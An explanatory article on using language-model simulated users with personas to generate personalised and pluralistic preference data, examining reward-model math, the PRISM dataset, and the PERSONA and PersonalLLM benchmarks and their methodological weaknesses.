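# Simulated users with detailed personas as a source of personalised and pluralistic preference data

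## Preference data, reward models and the reasons for simulating users

A simulated user is a program that supplies preference judgements in place of a person. It is usually a language model. Researchers give it a written description of someone, called a persona, and ask which of two answers to a question that person would choose. Developers need such judgements because they train chatbots partly on what people prefer. Researchers who want a chatbot to serve people with different tastes and values also need to know who preferred what, and such records are scarce. Simulated users can produce them in any quantity, but their choices may mainly reflect the default preferences of the generator, the language model that plays the users or writes their personas. Its default preferences are the choices it makes with no persona.

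### From choices to scores

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a given user prefers. Developers use many pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts how much people will prefer it. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can write down rules for it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

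The standard reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and then writes that strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number. The probability that a user prefers response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

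The chance that the user picks A depends only on the margin, which is A's score minus B's. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. During training, each pair adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the winner's score minus the loser's. The penalty is large when the model scored the loser higher, and training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty.

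### What pooling does to a minority

In pooled training, the developer trains the model on many users' labels together, without identifying who gave which label. Suppose 60% of users firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. If the model predicts A with probability q, the average penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6. The margin that yields this probability is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. That margin correctly reflects the split in the population, but a chatbot that always picks the higher-scoring response gives A to everyone, including the 40% who prefer B.

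A population in which every user was nearly indifferent and picked A six times in ten would produce the same margin of 0.41. Pooled labels cannot distinguish the two populations, although only the first contains people whom the chatbot serves badly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine an assistant that helps school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training on users' feedback, the assistant mentions the grant less often, which is a small gain for most users and a serious loss for the students who depend on the grant.

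Later training widens the gap. Developers normally penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, and β is the strength of that penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that with two responses the optimal chatbot produces each one in proportion to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to the tenth power or higher. If the chatbot started with no leaning either way, at β = 0.1 an 80/20 split of opinion becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. By the same formula, the 60/40 split becomes roughly 98 to 2. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that without any penalty a majority of 51% is enough for the chatbot to give the majority's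 response every time.

With more than two candidate responses, an idealised pooled reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often annotators prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This rewards broad acceptability, and Halpern and colleagues repeat the long-standing criticism that bland options beat distinctive ones that some people love and others reject.

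Not all disagreement between raters is worth preserving. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, a widely used comparison dataset, and add that much of it is probably random noise. Anyone modelling individual users has to separate lasting differences in taste from people's ordinary inconsistency.

### Pluralistic and personalised training

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models serve people with differing values rather than one average user. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines several ways for a model to do so. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. An Overton pluralistic chatbot presents the whole range of reasonable answers, including A and B. A distributionally pluralistic chatbot answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A steerably pluralistic chatbot follows whichever perspective someone has asked it to take.

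A personalised reward model takes the user as an additional input, so the margin between responses A and B can be positive for one person and negative for another. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) counts such models as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, prefer to separate personalisation from pluralism, because a system can predict one user correctly without covering the population, or match the population well without giving a suitable response to anyone in it. Their reason is a good one however the models are classified, since a simulator can also predict individual users well but misrepresent the population, or the reverse.

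### The data that real people have supplied

PRISM is the dataset that appears most often in this literature. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries at the end of 2023. Each participant first completed a survey covering their demographic details, a short description of their values in their own words, and the instructions they would give an ideal AI system. They then held about six conversations with language models, some on any subject they liked, some on a topic related to their values and some on a controversial topic. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, all linked to the participants' profiles. The sample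 leans White, Western and educated, everyone in it speaks English, and the researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words.

Community Alignment, a larger dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, which makes their disagreement visible.

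That dataset was designed to address a problem that also affects simulated users. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people to choose among responses selected to differ in values. Opinions varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, clustered at the secular and individualist end, and their answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. People who want such a response can't show it by choosing among the others. The researchers therefore asked one model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". Simulated users, like human annotators, can't reveal different preferences when they have to choose between two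 near-copies.

Newer datasets of real choices contain few decisions per person. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded 44,226 decisions by 8,167 players of interactive stories, an average of about 5.4 per player.

### Why researchers simulate anyway

Cost is the most obvious reason to simulate users, though a single round of data collection is not overwhelmingly expensive. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 per person and a little under £16,000 for all 1,500 people, before staff and platform fees. Community Alignment paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. But the cost recurs, because a label covers only the responses that the person saw, and a newly trained model writes new ones.

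In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) argue for simulation on the grounds that later researchers cannot test a new model or training method with PRISM's human respondents under the original conditions, and so cannot compare methods fairly. Going back to the participants is possible but slow. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 of the 1,500 two years later and compared them with their simulated counterparts. Any research group can use a simulated user at any time, provided that the generator stays available and unchanged.

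Individual people also supply few labels. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 19 comparisons per participant in PRISM and 67 per annotator in Community Alignment. That is little data for learning one person's taste across all the subjects they might ask a chatbot about, especially if some comparisons have to be set aside for testing. A simulator can label thousands of pairs as the same user.

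### Two personas and two kinds of label

A demographic persona lists the categories to which a person belongs. An invented example:

> Woman, 58, widowed, lives in Ohio, high-school diploma, Catholic, works part-time.

A rich persona goes on to history, values and habits:

> Denise is 58 and lives outside Dayton. She nursed her husband through four years of Parkinson's disease and distrusts anyone who hurries her into a decision. She keeps the parish accounts and reads contracts to the last line. Letters that offer sympathy before getting to the point irritate her. She believes families should look after their own, though her sister's move to a care home has made her less sure what that means.

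Suppose the prompt is a request for advice about an ageing parent. Response A starts by comforting the user and suggests a family conversation, while response B lists the types of care and their costs. With the demographic persona, the generator can draw only on its associations with widowed Catholic women in Ohio, whereas the rich persona includes a reason to choose B. Castricato and colleagues also give their personas a demographic and an individual part, and cite earlier work in which personal values influenced preferences more strongly than group membership did.

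Denise does not exist, so we cannot ask her whether B is the right answer. A first-person label is a preference stated by the person the profile describes, as in PRISM's ratings. A third-party label is a guess, by a human or a model, at what the person in a profile would prefer. Invented personas can only have third-party labels, which limits what some checks on simulators can establish. *PERSONA*, for instance, had human participants imitate the same personas as the language models and measured how closely the two agreed. High agreement means that the humans and the models read a description in the same way, but both could still be wrong about a real person with that profile.

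### Measuring agreement

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the simulated user picks the response that the real person picked. The 50% expected from random guessing is often the wrong baseline, because in the 60/40 population a simulator that answers A for everyone is right 60% of the time without using any information about individuals.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each judge makes each choice:

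κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges might each pick the longer response 80% of the time and agree on 74% of pairs. If they chose independently, they would both pick the longer response on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both pick the shorter on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%.

| Out of 100 pairs | Both pick the longer | Both pick the shorter | They differ |
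|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 67 | 7 | 26 |
| Expected by chance | 64 | 4 | 32 |

Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Nearly all of the 74% agreement comes from a shared preference for longer responses.

When users rank several responses or models, researchers often use Kendall's tau to compare two rankings. They count the pairs of items that are in the same order in both rankings, subtract the pairs that are in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Four items make six pairs, so if two rankings of four items differ only by a swap of two neighbours, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

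A simulator should not be expected to score 1, because people do not fully agree with themselves. The self-consistency ceiling is the rate at which people agree with judgements they gave earlier or when asked in a different way. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues converted each participant's ratings of four models into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly in the same trial. The mean tau was 0.57, and the favourite was the same in 68.8% of trials, so a simulator that scores 0.5 on such data is doing well.

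A person's agreement with herself is a practical ceiling on a simulator's accuracy, but a simulator could in theory exceed it. If someone reports her settled preference correctly 80% of the time and errs at random otherwise, she will agree with herself on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs when asked twice. A simulator that knew her settled preference would match her answers on 80%.

### Three questions for every case

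Accuracy, kappa and tau against first-person labels measure how well the simulation matches the individual. These scores are compared with the ceiling and with the score from always predicting the majority choice.

Whether a simulator matches the spread of opinion must be tested separately from whether it predicts individual choices. If 60% of users prefer A, a simulator that answers A for everyone predicts 60% of individuals correctly but shows no disagreement. One that assigns A to a random 60% of users reproduces the split exactly but predicts only 52% of individuals correctly. Matching the overall split can also hide errors about groups. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and the model reverses the two rates. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but each group's figure is wrong by 60 percentage points.

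The usual measure of whether training on simulated choices helps real people is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's response to another's. Here the judges have to be real users. Imperfect labels may still train a useful model if their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel as the data grow. But the generator's own default preferences bias every label in the same direction, so adding data reinforces that bias in the trained model.

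## PERSONA: a census-based population played by GPT-4

PERSONA consists of 1,586 invented Americans and 317,200 preference pairs that record which responses they would supposedly choose. Castricato and colleagues at Stanford University and the AI company SynthLabs published it in July 2024 so that researchers could compare training methods on a fixed population. OpenAI's GPT-4 plays every member of that population and wrote both responses in every pair.

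### Building the population

Published census tables mostly count one attribute at a time, such as how many Americans are over 70 or how many were born in the Philippines, and rarely show how attributes combine in one person. Castricato and colleagues therefore started from the Public Use Microdata Sample of the American Community Survey, which contains individual respondents' answers. They sampled attributes that seldom contradict one another, assembled them into profiles and asked GPT-4 to reject any that made no sense, such as a child earning hundreds of thousands of dollars. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles.

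The remaining details come from outside the census. A program assigned each persona a level for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using probabilities from a standard questionnaire. It drew core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list the researchers compiled by hand. GPT-4 then wrote the open-ended entries, guided by a few categories, such as lifestyle, that the researchers selected for each persona.

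A finished profile has up to 33 fields. One published example is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, gardens and gestures as she speaks. Another is a 10-year-old girl who hums while concentrating and is "Too young to have political views". Both count as rich personas, but most fields hold only a word or a phrase, and nothing explains how the retiree came to her opinions.

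The personas' demographics closely match the census. Their opinions may not match those of real Americans, because the census survey doesn't ask about religion or politics, so those fields must come from the later steps. Religion and politics probably matter more than ancestry or health insurance on controversial questions. Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos avoid this problem in *MPTA* by building personas from real people's answers to large surveys of values and beliefs.

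PERSONA is still unusually specific about whom it represents. Of the 63 persona studies reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025), 43% targeted the "general population" and only 35% discussed representativeness. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that their personas cover only the United States, and add that GPT-4 may play Americans well because its training data over-represents them.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

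PERSONA takes its questions from the 8,011 opening prompts in PRISM's conversations. Castricato and colleagues dropped prompts that had fewer than five words or no question mark, and used GPT-4 to filter out those unlikely to divide opinion. That left 3,868 prompts, of which they reserved 868 for testing.

PERSONA paired prompts with personas at random, although PRISM's participants had chosen their own topics. If the topics had matched the personas, a model could have learned which group usually asks about a topic and given that group's opinion to anyone who raised it. Random pairing prevents this, but it also assigns personas questions they would be unlikely to ask, so a 10-year-old could be judging an answer about pension reform.

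Suppose the retired gardener receives the question "Should city centres ban private cars?" The question and answers here are invented, but the steps are those of the paper:

1. GPT-4 answers without seeing a profile. It weighs cleaner air against the difficulties for shops and disabled residents, and takes no side. Castricato and colleagues treat this default answer as the one suited to a "representative" user.
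2. GPT-4 receives the gardener's profile and criticises the answer from her point of view.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer. The new version opens with walking and green space and mentions the shops briefly.
4. The researchers label the rewrite as the response that the gardener prefers.

No human or model chooses between the two answers before they are labelled. Castricato and colleagues chose this method because two ordinary samples from GPT-4 might have been nearly identical, whereas rewriting guarantees a difference.

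The instructions for the criticism and the rewrite also tell GPT-4 that every persona "prefers short answers" and will hate a long one, a preference that appears in no profile. The rewrite must use fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the original, stay "subtle and indirect", and avoid mentioning the persona's exact attributes.

Each persona has 200 pairs:

| Source of the prompts | Purpose | Pairs per persona | Total pairs |
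|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 training prompts | Training | 100 | 158,600 |
| The same 3,000 prompts | Testing | 50 | 79,300 |
| 868 reserved prompts | Testing on new questions | 50 | 79,300 |

Castricato and colleagues released a smaller version publicly, with about 1,000 personas and 200,000 pairs.

### What a reward model can learn from these labels

To check the assumed labels, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play the personas and choose between the two answers. It picked the rewrite 96% of the time. They do not report how often it would pick the gardener's rewrite while playing somebody else. If it picked that rewrite 90% of the time as a truck driver from Texas, most of the 96% would reflect what GPT-4 prefers for anyone rather than the gardener's taste.

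No persona in PERSONA prefers the default answer. Each training prompt goes to about 79 personas on average (1,586 × 150 / 3,000), and all of their labels favour the rewritten text. A reward model can therefore reach a very low training loss without using the profile, by learning to tell rewrites from default answers through clues such as brevity or one-sided emphasis. This is an inference that the researchers did not test.

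Such a model would also do well on PERSONA's test pairs, which follow the same rule. It would fail if it had to choose between an answer written for the gardener and one written for the truck driver, but PERSONA contains no such pairs. A personalised reward model could still learn what distinguishes the two personas, since their rewrites differ in content, but it can fit the labels without doing so.

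*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in which a reward model trained mostly on sycophantic preferred responses fails to rank good responses above bad ones when the good ones do not flatter. A reward model trained on PERSONA could come to rely on signs of tailoring in the same way. Also, unlike the personas, real people sometimes like the default, as many participants in the survey by Zhang and colleagues did.

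*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) lists PERSONA among the synthetic datasets that researchers turned to because no large, general collection of individual preferences existed. Some later work labels pairs in much the same way. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred response with a profile and a model without the profile wrote the rejected one.

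Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) make the most direct criticism in *WikiPersonas*. They class PERSONA's responses as biased because GPT-4 used the profile to write them, whereas a developer collecting preferences from new users knows nothing about those users beforehand. They also warn that a profile in the prompt can influence the response too strongly.

Their own dataset covers 50 famous people. They sampled 50 responses per question without revealing who was asking, and kept four that differed in content but received similar scores from a general reward model. GPT-4 then chose the best one for each person. When several people share a question, one may prefer a response that another rejects, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising a single kind of text. The labels are still GPT-4's guesses about what these celebrities would prefer.

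Two other projects address the same weakness. *FSPO* (2025) generates two responses from different viewpoints, picks the preferred one at random and adjusts the persona to fit that choice. The benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs responses of equivalent general quality, so they should differ only in how well they fit the user's needs.

### People imitating the personas

Castricato and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people. They recruited 80 workers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each worker answered 10 questions. The researchers told workers to choose as the persona would, regardless of their own preferences, and promised a bigger bonus for better written reasons. They took the majority answer from three of the four workers and kept the fourth as a spare.

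GPT-4's kappa with these human answers was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement was 50%, GPT-4 matched the human answers on eight or nine questions out of ten in that range, and a single changed answer would move kappa by 0.2. The check covered 200 combinations of persona and question in total.

Both the workers and GPT-4 gave third-party labels, so a real 73-year-old woman with the gardener's background might disagree with both. Tang and colleagues cite the result only as evidence that GPT-4 can replace a person who guesses someone else's preference, and they call GPT-4 less reliable as a replacement for the person whose preference is being guessed.

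SynthLabs claims more in its *Dataset Card for PERSONAS (Synthetic-Personas)*, which reports a strong correlation with "real human preferences" and recommends the data as a surrogate for them on controversial subjects. The check can't support that claim, because no participant gave a preference of their own. Kirk and colleagues later compared simulated users with the real people whose profiles the simulated users had received.

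It is unclear from the published results which model imitated the personas best. Castricato and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mistral Large. In the main text, they write that Llama 3 and Mistral Large agreed with the human workers more than GPT-4 and Qwen 2 did. In a figure caption, they also name Llama 3 and Mistral Large as the best, but then list Llama 3 with GPT-4 among the models with "relatively low accuracy". Both passages place GPT-4, which produced the whole dataset, in the weaker group, and both remain in the peer-reviewed version of January 2025.

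### Removing one attribute at a time

A simulated user's choices might depend on only one of its 33 attributes, such as party affiliation. To test this, Castricato and colleagues built 40 small personas for each attribute, giving each persona three other attributes. They then added the attribute under study to a copy of each persona and compared the two versions' choices on 20 questions. A low kappa between the versions meant the added attribute had changed many choices.

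No single attribute dominated, which is useful evidence against the crudest kind of stereotyping, where the generator reduces a profile to one label. The small personas made this a fairly demanding test, since one attribute can dominate more easily among four than among 33. But each kappa rests on only 20 choices, and some changes may be random variation in the model's output, which running the same persona twice would have measured. The test also cannot establish that an attribute moved a choice in the same direction as it would move a real person's.

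### The benchmark scores

SynthLabs' *PERSONA Bench*, the accompanying benchmark, tests whether a model can tailor its answers to a persona. The model is given a profile and answers a question. GPT-4 then grades the answer against the same profile, as either suitably personalised or needing another revision. The scores Castricato and colleagues published are for models from 2024 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

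When the models could not see the profile, about 5% of their answers passed, almost regardless of model size. Castricato and colleagues attribute the low score to the missing information, which is surely part of the reason. The score also depends on how readily GPT-4 accepts an untailored answer, and in the label check it had rejected the default answer 96% of the time. A real population would include some people who were content with an untailored answer.

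SynthLabs later added a stricter test, available only through its online service. It pairs personas with known differences, uses questions that should get a different answer for each, and compares the model's output with reference answers. This comes closer to checking whether an answer suits one person and not another.

Given the profile, every model tested did best when it first summarised the parts relevant to the question. When GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with the full profiles, age and lifestyle were the attributes most often left out. Castricato and colleagues suggest that these mattered least to PRISM's questions. The gain implies that the models used a long list of attributes poorly unless they first picked out the relevant ones, so adding this step may help anyone building simulated users.

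The effect of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is less clear. The main text reports that it lowered scores, often severely, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives the opposite result.

In a further test, pass@16, a model had up to 16 attempts at each answer and succeeded if any of them passed. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were among the worst performers, and Llama 3 70B overtook every OpenAI model tested. GPT-4 was the judge, so it evidently did not favour models just because OpenAI made them.

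A model's pass@16 score depends on how much its attempts vary, as well as how often each one succeeds. Suppose two models each succeed on 20% of single attempts. If the first model's attempts are independent, at least one of 16 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. If the second model repeats the same answer every time, its pass@16 score is still 20%. Repetitive answers could therefore explain the weak results of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, though Castricato and colleagues do not report how much the attempts varied.

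## PersonalLLM: simulated users made from mixtures of reward models

*PersonalLLM* represents each simulated user with ten weights instead of a written persona. Each weight applies to one of ten existing reward models, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of those models' scores. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) wanted a large population whose tastes were not just a matter of race, gender or a liking for long answers. They also wanted to avoid GPT-4, which plays every user in PERSONA, because it is expensive and its behaviour can drift over time.

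### Eight good answers to each prompt

The dataset contains 10,402 prompts, drawn at random from public collections of chatbot requests. Eight strong language models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered every prompt. Zollo and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts for testing. They stored all ten reward models' scores for every response, so computing a new user's choices takes only multiplication and addition.

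In many preference datasets, one response is plainly better and nearly everyone would choose it. Eight good answers should divide opinion more, though this depends on the prompt. The sample entry in the paper asks for five words that rhyme with "cat". The answers differ little except in their rhymes and formatting, so preferring one reveals almost nothing about a person.

### A user as a set of weights

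For user i, prompt x and response y, the score is

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + w_i2 · RM_2(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y)

where RM_b is the score from reward model b and w_ib is the weight that user i places on it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

An invented example with three reward models shows how two simulated users, Ana and Ben, come to disagree. The prompt is "I lost my job today. What should I do this week?" Ana's weights on models X, Y and Z are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while Ben's are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

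| Response | X | Y | Z | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a short checklist | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| B: a detailed plan with a budget | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| C: sympathy and two suggestions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| D: advice to pray and see a priest | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

Ana's score for response A is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. She ranks the responses A, B, C, D, and Ben ranks them B, C, A, D. The system contains no written description of either user.

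Zollo and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how even the weights are. If α is very large, every user weights the ten models almost equally, so the users all agree. If α is very small, each user puts nearly all the weight on one model, and the population splits into ten groups. The researchers tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used 0.05 in most later experiments.

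Even at α = 0.05, the thousand simulated users fall roughly into ten groups, each dominated by one reward model. With ten models, the squares of a user's weights add up on average to (1 + α)/(1 + 10α), which is 0.70 when α is 0.05. A user's largest weight is at least as big as that sum of squares, so on average at least 70% of the weight falls on a single model.

### The comparison with persona prompting

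Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users, made from mixtures of reward models, with users defined by written profiles. Both populations chose their favourites among the eight responses to each test prompt.

| Share of prompts on which … | Mixtures | Written profiles |
|---|---|---|
| one response wins a majority of users | about 50% | about 90% |
| at least five responses are somebody's favourite | about 60% | about 30% |

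The profiles came from PersonaHub, a large database of personas. Zollo and colleagues report using 500 profiles in the 2024 preprint and 1,000 in the published version, but the results are the same in both.

PersonalLLM gave the profiles to FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, one of the ten reward models in its mixtures, whereas PERSONA had a chat model play each person. Ordinary training does little to make a reward model change its scores when a description of a person comes first.

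Other experiments suggest that this matters. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven reward models, apparently including three of PersonalLLM's ten, on questions from American opinion polls. Elle added a demographic description to the prompt in three different ways and measured how well each model's opinions then matched that group's. The effects were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the group better without the description.

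Some newer systems respond more to user profiles. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two trained reward models and four chat models acting as judges, giving each a profile with about 200 statements of a user's values and four of their style preferences. The best accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with it. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%, but the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The gap of about 25 points still indicates that models have trouble using relevant facts when the profile is long.

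PersonalLLM therefore shows that ten reward models disagree more than one reward model does when it is given different profiles. It does not show whether mixtures are more varied than a capable chat model playing the same people. Chat models also tend to give uniform answers in these roles, because their default preferences show through, but this needs to be measured separately.

Greater variety isn't necessarily more realistic either. If a thousand users picked among eight responses at random, no response would win a majority and all eight would have supporters. Zollo and colleagues have no human votes on the same responses, so nobody can tell whether 50% or 90% is closer to the truth.

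PersonalLLM provides some evidence that the variety among its simulated users is more than noise. The users disagreed more over prompts containing words such as "opinion" or "poem" than over prompts beginning with "who" or "when". Users based on written profiles showed the same pattern, however, so this doesn't favour mixtures. Simple features such as length and formality predicted the mixture users' choices less well than the baseline users' choices. This is better evidence for mixtures, since real tastes are probably complicated too, although arbitrary choices would also be hard to predict.

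### Matching the answers to opinion polls

The claim that these users resemble real people rests on OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research polls of Americans. Zollo and colleagues report that their simulated population has a representativeness score of 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, and the best score for 59 of 60 demographic groups. However, their tables, which list four language models for comparison, show it scoring highest outright for 58 groups. The small model ada ties with it at 0.811 for very conservative respondents and scores higher, 0.835 to 0.832, for people who did not finish high school.

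The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving 10% of people by one step on the answer scale adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two steps adds 0.2. In the version Elle sets out, a question with N ordered answers scores 1 − d/(N − 1), where d is the distance, and the final score is the average over all questions.

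One poll question asks how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions. Suppose real opinion divided as in the first row below. The percentages are invented.

| | Very worried | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Simulated users answering at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |
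| Simulated users all giving the commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Random answers easily beat the unanimous ones, although only the unanimous users show any knowledge of what people think. The published scores follow a similar pattern. The small model ada scores higher than the much more capable text-davinci-003 for all 60 groups, including Black Americans (0.823 against 0.702). This is probably because ada spread its answers widely while text-davinci-003 concentrated on one, not because ada understood Americans better. Zollo and colleagues do not report what a population answering at random would score, so 0.839 is hard to interpret.

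Single reward models also provide some indirect evidence for the suspicion that a high score can come from how a model's scores are spread. Elle turned each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities, which are more even when the scores are close together. On questions built from PRISM, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, and the choice of model affected this figure more than the choice of demographic group did. Elle used a different distance measure there, so these numbers are not comparable with 0.839.

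Even a perfect score would not show whether individual simulated users resemble real people. Zollo and colleagues compared the same simulated population with every group, and it scored 0.834 against Democrats and 0.812 against Republicans. These scores did not require any simulated user to answer like a Democrat throughout. The calculation also treats each question separately, so a population whose opinions on guns, taxes and religion were unrelated could score as well as one with realistic combinations of opinions.

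### Preferences that no mixture can have

If all ten reward models rank one response above another, every simulated user does so too. Take responses C and D to the same prompt. For user i, the difference in score is

R_i(C) − R_i(D) = w_i1 · [RM_1(C) − RM_1(D)] + … + w_i10 · [RM_10(C) − RM_10(D)]

Every bracket is positive because all the models score C higher. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so at least one is positive. The sum is therefore positive, and the user prefers C whatever the value of α. In the earlier example, X, Y and Z all score sympathy above the advice to see a priest, so that population cannot include a devout user whose first choice is that advice.

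How often this matters depends on how much reward models' preferences overlap. The six models that Ghate and colleagues tested largely agreed on five of ten questions about values. They leaned towards responses that give God and national pride little importance, and most also preferred long answers. None of the six is among PersonalLLM's ten, so this finding is a reason for concern but doesn't show how much the ten overlap. The responses that users choose from narrow the range of preferences further. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling from chat models seldom produces a response with traditional values, so a user who wanted one would rarely find it among the eight.

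Mixing reward models can also prevent a compromise response from being any user's favourite, even when no model ranks it last. Suppose two models score response A at 3 and 0, response B at 0 and 3, and response C at 1 and 1. A user with weight w on the first model and 1 − w on the second gives A a score of 3w and B a score of 3(1 − w). At least one of these scores is always 1.5 or more, while C always scores 1, so C is never the favourite. In PersonalLLM, at least half of the eight responses were no user's favourite on roughly 40% of prompts, but the published figures don't show how many of those responses could not be the favourite under any mixture.

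Adding the scores is also a problem because reward models have no common unit. Training sets only the gaps between a model's scores, and it sets them to fit that model's own data. If model Y in the example used numbers ten times as large, Ana's score for the detailed plan would rise from 1.1 to 3.8, while the checklist would stay at 1.7. She would then prefer the plan, the response Y scores highest, even though Y has only a tenth of her weight. Rescaling each model's scores to a similar spread before adding them would reduce the problem, but Zollo and colleagues describe no such step.

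One of the ten reward models in *PersonalLLM* is also labelled a "cost" model, which suggests that a high score means a worse response. If so, its sign should be reversed before it enters the sum, but Zollo and colleagues do not mention doing this. A footnote in *Personalized Soups*, which they cite as earlier work on personalisation, had already reported better results with one reward model than with several, and suggested that the cause was the difficulty of putting different models' signals on a common scale.

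### The case for an unrealistic test

Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a hard environment for developing methods, and do not claim that these users faithfully represent people. They compare PersonalLLM with ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures used to test image recognition. They argue that although telling apart 120 breeds of dog is an artificial task, methods that improved on ImageNet also improved in real applications.

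This is a fair defence of the design as a way to test whether a method can learn individual preferences. The formula defines each user completely, so it can score any new response exactly and repeatably, which neither a human panel nor a changing commercial model can do. A researcher can hide the weights, reveal a few choices and check whether a method recovers the user's taste. But ImageNet's pictures are photographs of real things, whereas PersonalLLM's users are simulated. Success in PersonalLLM carries over to people only if their disagreements have a similar structure. The benchmark also favours methods that assume users are weighted sums, because its users are built that way.

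Zollo and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a small chat model, up to five examples of responses that a simulated user had liked and measured the user's score for its next answer. The examples helped, but so did disliked responses falsely labelled as liked. The researchers attribute this to the fact that stronger models wrote all the examples, so Llama could learn from them to write better in general. A rise in a simulated user's score may therefore have little to do with that user. In a second experiment, the system looked for examples among the choices of 10,000 other simulated users with similar tastes. This helped slightly when a user's own history was irrelevant to the new prompt.

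### Learning the functions as well as the weights

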